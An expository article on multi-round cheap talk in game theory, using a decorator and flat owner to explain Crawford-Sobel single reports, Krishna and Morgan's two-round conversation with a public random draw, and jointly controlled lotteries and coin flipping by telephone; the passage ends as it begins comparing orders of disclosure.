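# Multi-Round Cheap Talk with Public Randomisation: What It Adds to a Single Report, and How to Order Disclosure

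## The problem, and what a single report can achieve

Cheap talk is costless, non-binding and unverifiable communication. Game theorists study it in situations where one person has information that another needs to make a decision, and the two prefer somewhat different decisions. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model, which economists have since applied to politics, finance and the design of organisations. In that model, the informed person speaks once and the other then acts. Real conversations run longer, and the participants can also introduce chance, for instance by tossing a coin in front of each other between remarks.

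*Cheap Talk*, a survey article by Krishna and Morgan (2018), lists more extensive communication among the ways a decision-maker can get more out of a biased expert, along with consulting further experts and writing contracts. For many conflicts of interest, though not all, several rounds of talk with a public random draw can leave the decision-maker better informed than any single report. In the standard model, the order that works is for the expert to make a coarse disclosure before anyone knows the result of the draw, which then determines whether a finer disclosure follows.

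### The parties and the terms

A decorator has agreed a fixed price to paint a flat. The owner has to move out during the work and must book a room in advance. The decorator has seen the walls and knows how many days the job needs, but the owner knows only that it could be anything from almost none to ten. If he books too few nights, he comes home to wet paint, and if he books too many, he pays for nights he doesn't need. The decorator would like him to stay away one day longer than the job needs, so that she doesn't have to hurry.

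She is the sender, the informed party who sends messages. He is the receiver, who hears them and chooses the action, here the number of nights. The state is the number of days the job needs. Game theorists also call it the sender's type, so "the type at 3" means a sender who knows that the state is 3. Before the talk, the receiver considers every length from zero to ten days equally likely. After a message, he considers which types would have sent it and updates his belief by Bayes' rule. The updated belief is called his posterior.

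An equilibrium is a sender strategy and a receiver strategy such that neither party can gain by changing only their own, and the receiver's posterior is consistent with the sender's actual strategy. Words have no fixed meaning here, and a message matters only because of which types send it. Dean (2017) remarks in the lecture slides *Cheap Talk* that the names of football teams would do as well.

There is always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the decorator talks at random and the owner ignores her. She loses nothing by talking at random if he ignores her, and he is right to ignore her if she does. In some games no better equilibrium exists. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) gives two examples: zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, and games where the receiver has two actions and the sender wants the same one in every state, as a salesman wants the sale whatever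 the customer needs. Talk can carry information only if the two parties' preferences overlap somewhere, as the decorator's and the owner's do, since neither wants him away for ten days over a two-day job.

### The indifference condition

If a sender of a given type sometimes sends one message and sometimes another, both messages must give her the same expected payoff, because otherwise she would stop sending the worse one. This indifference condition is the main constraint on what cheap talk can do.

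Forges (2019), in *Games with incomplete information*, works through an example by Andrés Salamanca in which the loss from the condition is easy to see. There are two states, and the receiver initially assigns probability 2/5 to state 1. The sender's payoff depends only on the receiver's action: 3 for action A, 2 for action B and 0 for action C. (A fourth action plays no part here.) Without further information, the receiver chooses C. He would be indifferent between A and C if he thought the two states equally likely, and he would choose B if he were sure of state 2.

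Now let the sender use two messages. In state 1 she always sends the first. In state 2 she sends the first with probability 2/3 and the second otherwise. The second message reveals state 2, so the receiver answers with B and the sender gets 2. The probability that the state is 1 and she sends the first message is 2/5. The probability that the state is 2 and she sends it is 3/5 × 2/3, which is also 2/5, so on hearing it the receiver thinks the states are equally likely. Because the sender uses both messages in state 2, the first must also give her 2. It does if the receiver answers it with A with probability 2/3 and C with probability 1/3. She therefore gets 2, compared with 0 if she had sent no message.

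The receiver would be just as happy to answer the first message with A every time, and the sender would seem to gain, but the message would then become uninformative. The sender would get 3 from the first message and only 2 from the second, so in state 2 she would never send the second, and the receiver would go back to C. A sender who could commit in advance to the two-thirds rule would avoid this, and Forges puts her expected payoff in that case at 2.8, but cheap talk gives her no way to commit. In a longer conversation, the same condition applies to every disclosure, with the payoff averaged over whatever may follow.

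### The uniform-quadratic model

If we measure the decorator's days in units of ten, the story becomes the standard example of the theory. The state θ is uniformly distributed on [0, 1]. The receiver chooses a number y and loses (y − θ)². The sender loses (y − θ − b)², where the bias b is how far her ideal action lies above his. The decorator's bias of one day in ten gives b = 1/10.

Complete honesty cannot be an equilibrium, because if the receiver took every number at face value, each type would add b to the truth. Take any two actions, y and a higher one y′, that the sender's messages lead to in equilibrium. A type prefers whichever is nearer to her ideal, θ + b, so types below θ* = (y + y′)/2 − b prefer y and types above it prefer y′. The types that bring about any one action therefore form an interval, and the sender in effect reports only which interval the state lies in.

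The same comparison shows why the report has to be coarse. All the types that bring about y lie at or below θ*. The receiver's best action for these types is their average, so y is that average and is at most θ*. Substituting the formula for θ* gives y′ − y ≥ 2b. Any two actions the sender can bring about are therefore at least twice the bias apart, so only finitely many fit between 0 and 1.

To find the intervals, write the cuts as a(0) = 0, a(1), and so on up to a(N) = 1. A receiver who learns only that the state lies between two neighbouring cuts chooses the midpoint. The type exactly at the cut a(i) must be indifferent between the interval below her and the interval above her, which means that her ideal a(i) + b lies halfway between the two midpoints:

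a(i) + b = ½ × [ (a(i−1) + a(i))/2 + (a(i) + a(i+1))/2 ]

Multiplying by four and collecting terms gives the cut-off rule:

a(i+1) = 2a(i) − a(i−1) + 4b

Each interval is 4b wider than the one below it. (Dean derives the same rule with the bias on the receiver's side, where the last term has a minus sign.) The sender wants to exaggerate, so a claim that the state is high has to be vaguer than a claim that it is low. Otherwise, types just below a cut would make the higher claim.

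Together with the end points 0 and 1, the rule fixes the cuts for any given number of intervals:

a(i) = i/N − 2b·i·(N − i)

The first cut, a(1) = 1/N − 2b(N − 1), must be positive, so N intervals are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b < 1. The largest whole number N that satisfies this condition is the largest number of intervals in any one-shot equilibrium. Two intervals need b < 1/4 and three need b < 1/12. At b = 1/4 the lower of two intervals has zero length, so from that point on the only one-shot equilibrium is babbling.

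Sobel and Crawford prove the interval structure for a wide class of preferences and prior beliefs, not just for this example. Their existence proof contained some incorrect statements, but the theorem is correct, and Kono and Kandori (2021) give a new proof.

How much does the receiver lose? Within an interval of width w his expected squared error at the midpoint is w²/12, and the state falls in that interval with probability w, so the interval adds w³/12 to his expected loss. The widths are 1/N + 2b(2i − N − 1), for i from 1 to N. Summing the cubes gives

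expected loss = 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

The first term is his loss with N equal intervals. The second is the extra loss because the intervals are unequal, which they must be for the types at the cuts to be indifferent. More intervals shrink the first term and increase the second, but the finest possible report is still the best one. Going from N − 1 intervals to N lowers the loss exactly when 2N(N − 1)b < 1, which is also the condition for N intervals to exist.

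| Bias b | Most intervals | Cuts | Receiver's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 or more | 1 | none | 0.0833 |
| 1/5 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.0608 |
| 1/10 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.0308 |
| 1/20 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 0.0159 |
| 1/100 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 0.0033 |

Even a bias of one part in a hundred allows only seven distinct messages, and the top one covers more than a quarter of all states.

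### The decorator's best report

At b = 1/10, there can be at most two intervals, because three would put the first cut at 1/3 − 4/10, which is negative. With two intervals, the cut is at 1/2 − 2/10 = 0.3, which corresponds to three days. The decorator can therefore credibly tell the owner only whether the job needs less or more than three days. He books one and a half days if she says less and six and a half if she says more.

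A decorator with a three-day job, exactly at the cut, wants the owner away for four days. That is two and a half days from either booking, so she is indifferent between them, as the type at the cut has to be. A decorator with a two-day job wants three days, which is closer to a booking of a day and a half than to one of six and a half, so she tells the truth. If the report instead split the range evenly, at five days, the owner would book either two and a half days or seven and a half. A decorator with a job of four and a half days wants five and a half, which is closer to seven and a half, so she would claim a long job. So would everyone else with a job of between four and five days.

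The receiver's expected loss in the 0.3 equilibrium is 0.3³/12 + 0.7³/12 = 37/1200, or about 0.0308. The general formula gives the same value as 1/48 + 1/100. Under babbling, the loss is 1/12, about 0.0833. In the owner's terms, his typical error (the root of the mean squared error) falls from about 2.9 days under babbling to about 1.8. An even split would reduce the loss to 1/48, about 0.0208, but it isn't credible. A longer conversation must therefore bring the loss below 37/1200 to improve on the 0.3 equilibrium.

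One number is enough for that comparison, because the two parties rank all equilibria alike before the state is known. The receiver always chooses the average of the states he still thinks possible, so his expected loss is the variance of the state given what he has heard. The sender's expected loss is that variance plus b². Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) point out in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* that this also holds for conversations of any length. At b = 1/10 the sender loses 49/1200 with the two-interval report and 112/1200 under babbling, so a decorator who had not yet seen the walls would want informative talk as much as the owner does.

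Once the sender knows her type, she may not prefer the informative equilibrium to silence. With a four-day job, she wants the receiver away for five days, which is what he would book if she told him nothing. In the informative equilibrium, he books six and a half. So a protocol can be better for both parties on average even though some sender types would prefer silence. The rules of a conversation therefore have to keep the sender honest when she already knows her type.

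### More talk about one state, or more states

A longer exchange between the decorator and the owner could take two forms, and the results for one do not carry over to the other. In multi-round talk, they discuss the same flat over several rounds, and the owner makes one booking at the end. The state stays fixed while his posterior changes. In repeated questioning, the owner has many flats, each with a new state, report and booking. He can look for patterns across jobs, such as a decorator who always reports a long job, and if he finds out afterwards how long the work took, he can stop believing her. He can do neither when they discuss a single flat, however many rounds they talk.

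Much of the theory of multi-round talk grew out of the study of repeated games with incomplete information, which Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler began in the 1960s. In the games that Forges surveys, chance picks the state once, at the start, and the players then act many times while it stays fixed. The results are therefore relevant to multi-round talk about one state, although the word "repeated" may suggest that a new state is drawn each round.

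### Why one truthful report is not always enough

By the revelation principle, a standard theorem, any outcome that two parties can reach in equilibrium by exchanging messages, however many, can also be reached with a single report to a mediator. The mediator is a neutral party who hears the sender privately and gives the receiver a recommendation, possibly a random one, by a fixed rule. The sender reports truthfully, and the receiver follows the recommendation. Extra rounds therefore appear to be unnecessary.

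In the proof, the mediator asks the sender for the state, privately simulates the whole conversation using both parties' strategies, and tells the receiver only the resulting action. A sender who lies to the mediator gets the same payoff as she would by imitating another type throughout the original conversation, which is never profitable in equilibrium. The receiver learns no more from the recommendation than he would have from the conversation, so he has no reason to disobey.

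All of this depends on the mediator keeping the report from the receiver. The decorator's best report can go through a mediator who recommends 0.15 for any report below 0.3 and 0.65 for any report above it. A sender at 0.28 is content to report 0.28, since her ideal of 0.38 is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65. Without the mediator, she would have to report directly to the receiver. If she said "0.28" and he believed her, he would choose 0.28, because he has not committed to choosing 0.15. But if he would believe 0.28, he would also believe 0.38, so she would say "0.38" and get exactly what she wants. Her truthful report is an equilibrium only when whoever hears it has committed to making limited use of it.

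In this instance the sender can manage without help by being vague. Goltsman and colleagues point out that, in general, a mediator who merely relays or censors what a single informed party says adds nothing, since that party could censor her own report. A mediator who randomises can add something. If the sender privately tosses a coin to choose between two messages, the indifference condition requires that both be equally good for her. If the coin is tossed after she reports, and somebody else acts on it, one result may be much worse for her than the other. She only has to prefer the gamble as a whole to what she would have got from a different report, which widens the range of things she can be willing to disclose. A mediator can supply such a gamble, and so can a random draw that both parties watch, provided it comes at the right point in their conversation.

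The revelation principle therefore sets an upper bound on what talk can achieve. A mediator can achieve every outcome that talk can, and some that it cannot. The theorem leaves open how many rounds two people need to get as close to that bound as they can without a mediator. Goltsman and colleagues note that Crawford and Sobel's restriction to a single message loses some generality. With a bias of 1/10, two rounds and one public draw are enough to bring the receiver's loss below 37/1200.

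## A conversation that beats the single report

The two-round conversation comes from Krishna and Morgan (2004), in *The art of conversation*. They keep Crawford and Sobel's model but let the expert and the decision-maker meet face to face before the expert writes a report. The decision-maker knows nothing about the state, but he can help create randomness. By speaking at the same time, the two can produce a public draw that neither controls, and the draw determines whether the expert's later report will count. According to the summary of a National Science Foundation project on the same question, listed on Grantome, the meeting makes the expert's advice more informative and benefits both sides.

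### The conversation at a bias of 1/10

In *Lecture 4*, notes for a game theory course at MIT, Wolitzky (2024) gives the following conversation for the decorator's bias of 1/10.

1. The decorator says whether the job needs less or more than two days (a state below or above 0.2).
2. If she says less, the talk ends and the owner books one night (action 0.1).
3. If she says more, they make the public draw. With probability 4/9 it stops the talk, and the owner books six nights (action 0.6).
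4. With probability 5/9 the talk goes on. The decorator then says whether the job needs less or more than four days, and the owner books three nights or seven (action 0.3 or 0.7).

The owner has no reason to change any of these bookings, because each is the midpoint of the states he still thinks possible: 0.1 for the range from 0 to 0.2, 0.6 for 0.2 to 1, 0.3 for 0.2 to 0.4, and 0.7 for 0.4 to 1.

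The decorator's incentives are easiest to check from the end. Suppose she has said "more than two days" and the talk continues after the draw. She then makes an ordinary single report about a state between 0.2 and 1. The type at 0.4 has an ideal of 0.5, which is 0.2 away from both 0.3 and 0.7, so she is indifferent between them. Lower types prefer 0.3 and higher types prefer 0.7. The upper interval is 0.6 wide and the lower one 0.2, a difference of 4b, as the cut-off rule requires.

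In the first round, the type to check is the one at 0.2, whose ideal is 0.3. If she says "less", she gets 0.1 and loses 0.2² = 0.04. If she says "more" and the talk goes on, she can have 0.3 and loses nothing. If she says "more" and the talk stops, which happens with probability 4/9, she gets 0.6 and loses 0.3² = 0.09. Her expected loss from saying "more" is 4/9 × 0.09, which is also 0.04.

It remains to show that everyone else has a strict preference for the truth. A type below 0.2 who falsely says "more" would, if she got to speak again, say "less than four days", because 0.3 is closer to her ideal than 0.7. For any state θ up to 0.4, the expected loss from saying "more" then exceeds the loss from saying "less" by

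5/9 × (θ + 0.1 − 0.3)² + 4/9 × (θ + 0.1 − 0.6)² − (θ + 0.1 − 0.1)² = ⅔ × (0.2 − θ)

The difference is positive below 0.2 and negative above it, so these types all tell the truth. Types above 0.4 want an action of at least 0.5, which is much closer to both 0.6 and 0.7 than to 0.1. No type can gain by lying in either round or in both.

A decorator with a job of a day and a half would like the owner away for two and a half days. Telling the truth gets her one night, and she would prefer three. If she claimed a longer job, she could get three nights if the draw let her speak again, but the owner would be away for six if it didn't. Measured as the squared difference in days from what she wants, her loss is 2.25 if she tells the truth and about 5.6 on average if she lies.

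### How much the two parties gain

The receiver's expected loss is again the sum of the cubed widths divided by twelve, with the two results of the draw weighted by their probabilities:

[ 0.2³ + 4/9 × 0.8³ + 5/9 × (0.2³ + 0.6³) ] / 12 = 0.36/12 = 0.0300

The best single report leaves the owner with a loss of 37/1200, or 0.0308. The conversation reduces this by only 1/1200, less than 3 per cent. The owner's typical error falls from 1.76 days to 1.73, or by about half an hour, which is too little to justify designing a procedure. The example matters because it shows that a conversation can do better than any single report.

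The decorator gains as much as the owner does. Before the state is known, her expected loss is always his plus b², here 0.01, so it falls from 0.0408 to 0.0400. Economists call the conversation an ex ante Pareto improvement because it raises both players' expected payoffs, measured before the sender learns her type.

Once she has seen the walls, whether she does better with the conversation or the single report depends on the length of the job. With a three-day job, she wants the owner away for four days. Either booking under the single report misses that by two and a half days, a loss of 6.25 in squared days, while the conversation reduces her expected loss to about 2.3. With a two-day job, she wants three days. The single report gives her a day and a half, a loss of 2.25, but under the conversation her loss is 4. Forges notes that senders who already know their type do not all rank the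 equilibria in this model the same way.

The owner's expected loss from the whole exchange also depends on the draw. If he knew in advance that the talk would go on, his expected loss would be 0.0193, well below that of the single report. If he knew that it would stop, his expected loss would be 0.0433, a good deal worse than the single report. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities of 5/9 and 4/9, is 0.0300. When the decorator says "more", the talk stops four times out of nine, and the owner gets a coarser answer than he would like. The better outcomes have to make up for these cases.

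### Why the chance of being cut off helps

If the talk always went on, the decorator would in effect choose among three intervals, with cuts at 0.2 and 0.4 and actions of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. A single report cannot sustain three intervals at this bias. The type at 0.2 would get her ideal action, 0.3, by saying "more", so she would say it, and so would every type down to 0.1, whose ideal is halfway between the first two actions. The owner could then no longer take "less" and "more" to mean what they did.

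If the talk always stopped, the choice would be between 0.1 and 0.6. Every type up to 0.25 would prefer 0.1, so the opposite would happen, and some decorators with jobs longer than two days would say "less". The probability of going on must therefore lie between these extremes. At 5/9, the temptation to exaggerate and the fear of being stuck with 0.6 balance exactly for type 0.2.

Much of the deterrent to saying "more" comes from the risk itself. With quadratic loss, the sender's expected loss from a gamble is the squared distance between her ideal and the average action, plus the variance of the action. For the type at 0.2, the average action after "more" is 5/9 × 0.3 + 4/9 × 0.6 = 0.433. This is 0.133 above her ideal, which adds about 0.018 to her expected loss, and the variance adds the other 0.022. A fixed action would have to be as high as 0.5 to deter her equally. Because she dislikes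 the risk, the actions that follow "more" can be lower on average, and so closer to the truth for types just above the cut.

As Wolitzky describes it, the sender with the most extreme information has the most to fear from the gamble when losses are convex, meaning that each further step from the ideal hurts more than the last. She confesses early to escape it, and the remaining types can then communicate over a narrower range of possibilities. In the example, only low types confess. A high type has no reason to avoid the draw, because 0.6 is much closer to what she wants than 0.1 is.

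The first two intervals, 0 to 0.2 and 0.2 to 0.4, have the same width, although the one-shot rule would require the second to be 0.4 wider than the first. The draw relaxes the rule at the first cut but not at the second, where the usual difference of 4b returns because no draw follows the second report. The decorator has to make her first statement before the draw. If she already knew that the talk would continue, she would face no risk and would exaggerate, just as she would if it always continued.

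Nothing prevents the owner from asking the second question after the draw comes up "stop", and he would like the answer. Once the decorator has said "more", his typical error is 2.3 days if he stops there and 1.5 days if he hears whether the job is shorter than four days. She would also be better off on average. They keep to the rule because they share an expectation that anything said after a stop is babble. Chen, Goltsman and colleagues (2017), in *Straight Talk*, make the general point that babbling can follow any history of messages and draws without upsetting the equilibrium.

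So the construction needs no outside enforcement, but both parties must believe that a stop is final. If the decorator expected the owner to ask the second question even after a stop, her first answer would lose its meaning. The first answer is credible because the owner is willing to act on a poor answer in four cases out of nine.

### Other small biases

The same conversation works for other biases once we adjust the cuts and the probability. Forges calls an equilibrium "monotonic" if the receiver's action rises with the sender's type. Krishna and Morgan's conversation is monotonic for either result of the draw. The actions are 0.1 and 0.6 if the talk stops, and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 if it goes on.

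For the best version, put the first cut at 2b. A sender who says "below" then gets the action b, which is precisely the ideal of the lowest type. If the talk stops after "above", the receiver chooses the midpoint of the rest, 1/2 + b. If it goes on, the cut-off rule puts the second cut at 1/2 − b, and the lower of the two actions is 1/4 + b/2. The type at the first cut has an ideal of 3b, and for her to be indifferent the probability p of going on must satisfy

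4b² = p × (1/4 − 5b/2)² + (1 − p) × (1/2 − 2b)²

The left-hand side is her loss from saying "below", and the right-hand side is her expected loss from saying "above". Solving for p gives

p = 4(1 − 8b) / [ 3(1 + 2b)(1 − 6b) ]

At b = 1/10 this is 5/9. It rises as the bias shrinks and reaches 1 at b = 1/18, where the draw is no longer needed and the construction reduces to the ordinary single report with three intervals. For biases below 1/18, the second report needs more than two intervals. With M intervals, the construction covers biases from 1/(2(M + 1)²) to 1/(2M²), so three intervals work down to 1/32 and four down to 1/50.

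The receiver's expected loss comes to b(1 − b)/3 throughout, which Goltsman and colleagues proved to be the least that any conversation, with or without a mediator, can achieve. Subtracting it from the loss under the best single report, with N intervals, gives the gain:

gain = ⅓ × [ 1/(2N) − bN ]²

| Bias b | Chance that talk goes on | Intervals in the second report | Loss, best single report | Loss, conversation | Reduction |
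|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0 | none | 0.0365 | 0.0365 | none |
| 1/10 | 5/9 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0300 | 2.7% |
| 1/12 | 16/21 | 2 | 0.0278 | 0.0255 | 8.3% |
| 1/18 | 1 | 2 | 0.0175 | 0.0175 | none |
| 1/20 | 15/16 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0158 | 0.6% |

The gain rises and falls as the parties' interests come closer together. Among biases up to 1/8, the conversation removes the largest share of the loss, a twelfth, at b = 1/12, the threshold below which a single report can use a third interval. The gain is zero at 1/18, 1/32, 1/50 and the other biases of the form 1/(2N²), because the first interval of the best single report is already 2b wide. These isolated values fit Krishna and Morgan's abstract, which claims an improvement in "(almost) all cases".

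All these figures depend on a uniform state and quadratic losses, which Chen and colleagues call a leading but very special case of Crawford and Sobel's model. With another prior or loss function, the cuts and the probability would change, and the conversation might no longer beat the single report.

The construction stops working at b = 1/8. Low types confess to avoid the risk of the coarse action that follows a stop. For the type at 2b, that action is 1/2 − 2b from her ideal, while the action she gets by confessing is 2b from it. At b = 1/8 the two distances are equal, so she would be indifferent even if the draw always stopped the talk. With a larger bias she prefers the coarse action to the one she gets by confessing, so no probability of stopping can make her confess.

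Monotonic equilibria with a different first cut survive beyond that point. Chen and colleagues put their limit at a bias of 1/4, which is also where informative single reports end. But Wolitzky notes that from 1/8 upwards these equilibria are less efficient than the best single report. For biases between 1/8 and 1/√8 (about 0.35), Krishna and Morgan give a second, non-monotonic conversation that does better, in which the middle types, rather than the lowest, identify themselves first.

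## How two parties make a random draw that neither can rig

The conversation at a bias of 1/10 needs a draw that lets the talk continue with probability 5/9. Neither the decorator nor the owner can be trusted to roll a die in private and announce the result, because once she has said "more than two days", both of them care how the draw comes out.

### Why neither party can run the draw alone

When the state is above 0.2, the owner's expected loss is about 0.023 if the talk goes on and 0.053 if it stops. He would therefore announce "go on" every time. If the decorator suspected nothing, this would cut his expected loss over the whole exchange from 0.0300 to 0.0193, a gain nearly thirteen times the honest conversation's advantage over the best single report. But she would suspect it, and her first answer would lose its meaning, as it does whenever she is sure the talk will go on.

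Whether the decorator prefers to stop or go on depends on the job. Stopping gives her the action 0.6, and going on lets her choose between 0.3 and 0.7. The action 0.6 is closest to her ideal when the state is between 0.35 and 0.55. If the job takes four and a half days, for example, she wants the owner away for five and a half, so she prefers six nights to three or seven. If she ran the draw, she would therefore announce "stop" when the state is in this range and "go on" otherwise.

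The announcement would then be one more message about the state. On hearing "stop", the owner would infer that the job takes three and a half to five and a half days and would want to book four and a half nights, not six. Nothing would deter exaggeration either, because a decorator with a job of a day and a half could say "more", announce "go on" and get three nights without risk.

People can safely toss their own coin when they don't mind how it lands. The receiver in Salamanca's example can toss a coin to choose between A and C because both are equally good for him. Forges notes that with only a single report, a joint draw achieves nothing that the receiver couldn't achieve by randomising on his own. In the decorator's case, the owner is not indifferent, because the draw decides whether he will learn more.

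### Matching coins

Forges credits the solution to a 1968 study by Aumann, Maschler and Richard Stearns. In the simplest jointly controlled lottery, each party privately tosses a fair coin, and both call out their results at the same moment. The talk continues if the coins match and stops if they differ.

Suppose the owner tosses honestly and the decorator doesn't. She calls heads with some probability q, which she can choose as she likes and vary with the length of the job. The probability of a match is

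q × ½ + (1 − q) × ½ = ½

whatever q is. The same holds if she is honest and he is not, so one honest coin is enough to fix the odds. The argument needs only that the other party's call does not depend on how that coin landed.

The odds of a match are the same for every job length, so the owner learns nothing about the state from whether the coins match. But the result changes the payoffs both parties can expect.

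Honest tossing is only a weak equilibrium. If one party tosses a fair coin, every call the other can make does equally well, so neither has a positive reason to toss. But if the owner stopped tossing and always called heads, a decorator who noticed could choose the result. A party who tosses a fair coin is safe without having to trust the other.

### Odds of five in nine, and unfair coins

For a 5/9 chance that the talk continues, each party secretly picks a number from 0 to 8, and they announce their numbers at the same time. They add the two numbers and take the remainder after dividing by nine. The talk continues if the remainder is between 0 and 4 and stops if it is between 5 and 8. For example, 7 and 6 add up to 13, which leaves a remainder of 4, so the talk continues. Whatever number the decorator picks, adding it to each of the owner's nine possible numbers produces every remainder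 exactly once. So if the owner is equally likely to pick any of the nine numbers, all the remainders are equally likely.

The same method works for any probability p. Each party names a number between 0 and 1, then they add the two, drop the whole-number part, and continue talking if the remainder is below p. *Robust communication on networks* (2020) uses this construction and defines the lottery as a rule for combining two independent random numbers so that the result has the required distribution, even if we fix either number at any value.

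The parties could also use only coins. In binary, 5/9 is 0.100011, with those six digits repeating. The parties keep tossing, writing 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, and compare each result with the next binary digit of 5/9. They stop tossing at the first difference, and the talk continues if their digit is smaller and ends if it is larger. Each toss has an even chance of producing a difference, so they need two on average.

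These methods work only if an honest party's coin is also fair. If the owner's coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the decorator can call heads and get a match 60 per cent of the time. In *Jointly Controlled Lotteries with Biased Coins*, Solan, Solan and Solan (2018) show how to correct for known biases by giving each pair of tosses a score. If each coin lands heads with probability 0.6, two heads score −0.16, two tails −0.36 and a mixed pair +0.24. If one side tosses honestly, the average score is zero whether the other side plays heads (0.6 × −0.16 + 0.4 × 0.24) or tails (0.6 × 0.24 + 0.4 × −0.36).

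The parties keep tossing until the squares of the scores add up to a large number fixed in advance. The total score then follows a bell curve almost exactly, no matter how one side has tried to steer it, and the parties can divide the curve into sections with the probabilities they want. A second method gives exactly those probabilities but has no time limit. A cheater can stall it forever, though this reveals who is cheating, but can't make any result more likely than it should be.

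### Why they must speak at the same moment

Whoever announces a number second can choose the result. If the decorator goes first, for example, the owner can pick whichever number makes the talk go on. Forges reports that Aumann and Hart (2003), in *Long Cheap Talk*, distinguish conversations with simultaneous messages from "polite talk", in which people take turns.

Extra turns do not help. Suppose the two make any fixed number of remarks, one at a time, and an agreed rule turns the full list of remarks into "go on" or "stop". Working backwards from the last remark shows that, at every point including the start, either the owner can guarantee "go on" or the decorator can guarantee "stop". If the owner can force the talk to go on, he always will. If the decorator can force a stop, she will do so whenever the job takes between three and a half and five and a half days. Either way, the odds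 are not 5/9 for every type.

Speaking at the same moment may not work. *Conversations* (2025), a model of two impatient people discussing several issues, assumes that when both disclose something at once, the contents are lost. The decorator and the owner could instead write their numbers on cards and turn them over together, though strictly that is more than talk. *Implementation of Communication Equilibria by Correlated Cheap Talk* (Vida and Forges, 2011) allows simultaneous messages but rules out shared devices such as urns and envelopes during the conversation, though players may receive private correlated signals before it starts.

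### An outside source

Theorists often replace the lottery with the assumption that both parties can watch a random event that neither controls. Chen and colleagues model this event as a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 after each of the sender's messages, independently of the state and earlier draws. According to Forges, the assumption is harmless in the setting of Aumann, Maschler and Stearns, where the players can produce the same effect by themselves.

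The decorator and the owner could use the last digit of the next state lottery draw, with 1 to 5 meaning "go on", 6 to 9 meaning "stop", and 0 sending them to the draw after that. They would have to name the draw in advance, or the owner could look through several lotteries afterwards and cite one that suited him. She must also give her first answer before the numbers are known. An outside source works even if neither of them tosses honestly, but both have to trust whoever runs it, whereas in a joint lottery each needs to trust only their own coin.

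### Tossing a coin by telephone

Two people who can only speak in turn can still make a random draw if one of them can commit to a choice without revealing it. *Coin Flipping by Telephone* (Blum, 1981) gives the example of a divorced couple, Alice and Bob, who live in different cities and must decide who gets the car. Neither would believe the other's report of a coin toss.

In the simplest version, Alice picks a whole number, puts it through a function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and reads Bob the output. She has now committed herself. Bob guesses whether her number is odd or even, she tells him the number, and he checks it by computing the function himself. The function has to hide even whether the number is odd, and Blum warns that functions as secure as this may not exist. He therefore builds a protocol on the difficulty of factoring:

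1. Bob multiplies two secret 80-digit primes of a suitable kind and sends Alice the product, n.
2. Alice picks a random number x and sends Bob the remainder of x² on division by n.
3. The numbers whose squares leave that remainder fall into two classes of equal size, which a quick calculation can tell apart. Bob guesses which class x belongs to.
4. Alice sends x, and Bob checks both the square and the class.

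Bob can do no better than guess, even with unlimited computing power, because what he received fits both classes equally well. Alice could cheat by producing a number from the other class, but finding one would give her the factors of n. The chess argument still applies in that Alice could force the result if she had unlimited computing power, but the protocol makes the calculation too long to carry out. Mathematicians have since factored numbers of 160 digits, so a modern version would need larger primes.

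### When one party can quit

Alice knows the result before Bob does. If she has lost, she can hang up and claim the line failed. Blum deals with this by having the parties sign their messages, so that a judge can force either of them to finish.

Without a judge, the problem has no complete solution. In *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, Cleve (1986) considers two computers that exchange messages for r rounds and then each output a bit, 0 or 1. When both are honest, their bits agree with probability at least ½ + ε. Cleve proves that one of them can cheat and shift the other's bit away from even odds by at least ε/(4r + 1). If honest computers always agree, ε is ½, and the bound is 10 percentage points for one round, about 1.2 for ten and 0.12 for a hundred.

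The proof uses the bit that each computer would output if the other quit at a given point. Before any message these two default bits are independent, and by the end they usually agree, so some message must make them more likely to agree. A computer cheating to get a 0 follows the protocol up to a chosen round and then checks its default bit. If the bit is 0, it sends one more message and then quits. Otherwise it quits at once. Cleve averages over 4r + 1 cheating strategies, nearly all of this kind, and shows that at least one must achieve the bound.

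The theorem assumes that messages come in turn, that the honest side must still output a bit when the other quits, and that quitting carries no penalty. Stronger encryption does not help, because the cheat needs little more computing power than an honest party, but more rounds can. Cleve describes a protocol that takes the majority of r separate tosses, with the honest side filling in random bits if the other disappears. Quitting shifts the count by at most one, which matters only when the count is close, so the bias is at most of the order of 1/√r. He left open whether some protocol could reduce the bias to 1/r.

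A small bias in the draw would do little harm to the decorator's conversation. If she could raise the chance of the conversation continuing by one percentage point, and the bookings stayed the same, the only decorators with a new reason to exaggerate would be those whose job fell within about twenty minutes of the two-day mark.

A penalty for quitting can remove the problem. *Tyche* (2024) describes a two-party lottery in which each side commits to a random bit and then reveals it, and a side that fails to reveal loses. Each side wins at least half the time by following the rules, so neither gains by quitting. The penalty works because each side is known to want to win.

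The owner's preference is also known, since he always wants the talk to go on. After the decorator's first answer, he and she can therefore make their draw as follows. He commits to a number from 0 to 8, for example with a suitable one-way function. She then names a number, and silence counts as 0. He reveals his number, and they take the remainder as before. If he refuses to reveal it, the talk stops.

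The owner sees the result first, but refusing to reveal his number can only cause a stop, which he wants to avoid. The decorator has to choose before she knows his number, so she can't change the odds by anything she says or by staying silent. Cleve's theorem still holds, because the owner can make a stop more likely by refusing, although he never wants to. The roles can't be swapped, because if the decorator revealed last, some types of decorator would gain by refusing, whichever result a refusal counted as.

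She could still undo the draw by declining to answer the second question. She might do this if the talk goes on and the job takes between three and a half and five and a half days, because she would rather have the six nights that a stop would have given her. The owner therefore has to treat silence as one of the two answers. If he takes it to mean "more than four days" and books seven nights, she gains nothing by keeping quiet.

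## What changes when the order of disclosure and draw changes

In the conversation at a bias of 1/10, the decorator answers one question, the two make a public draw and, if the draw allows it, she answers a second question. They could take the same steps in another order, or leave out the draw. At this bias, only the original order beats the best single report:

| Order of steps | Owner's lowest expected loss |
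|---|---|
| Answer, answer | 0.0308 |
| Draw, answer, answer | 0.0308 |
| Answer, answer, draw | 0.0308 |
| Answer, draw, answer | 0.0300 |

### Two answers with no draw between them

If the owner always asks both questions and the decorator always answers both, anything they can achieve this way, they can also achieve with one message.

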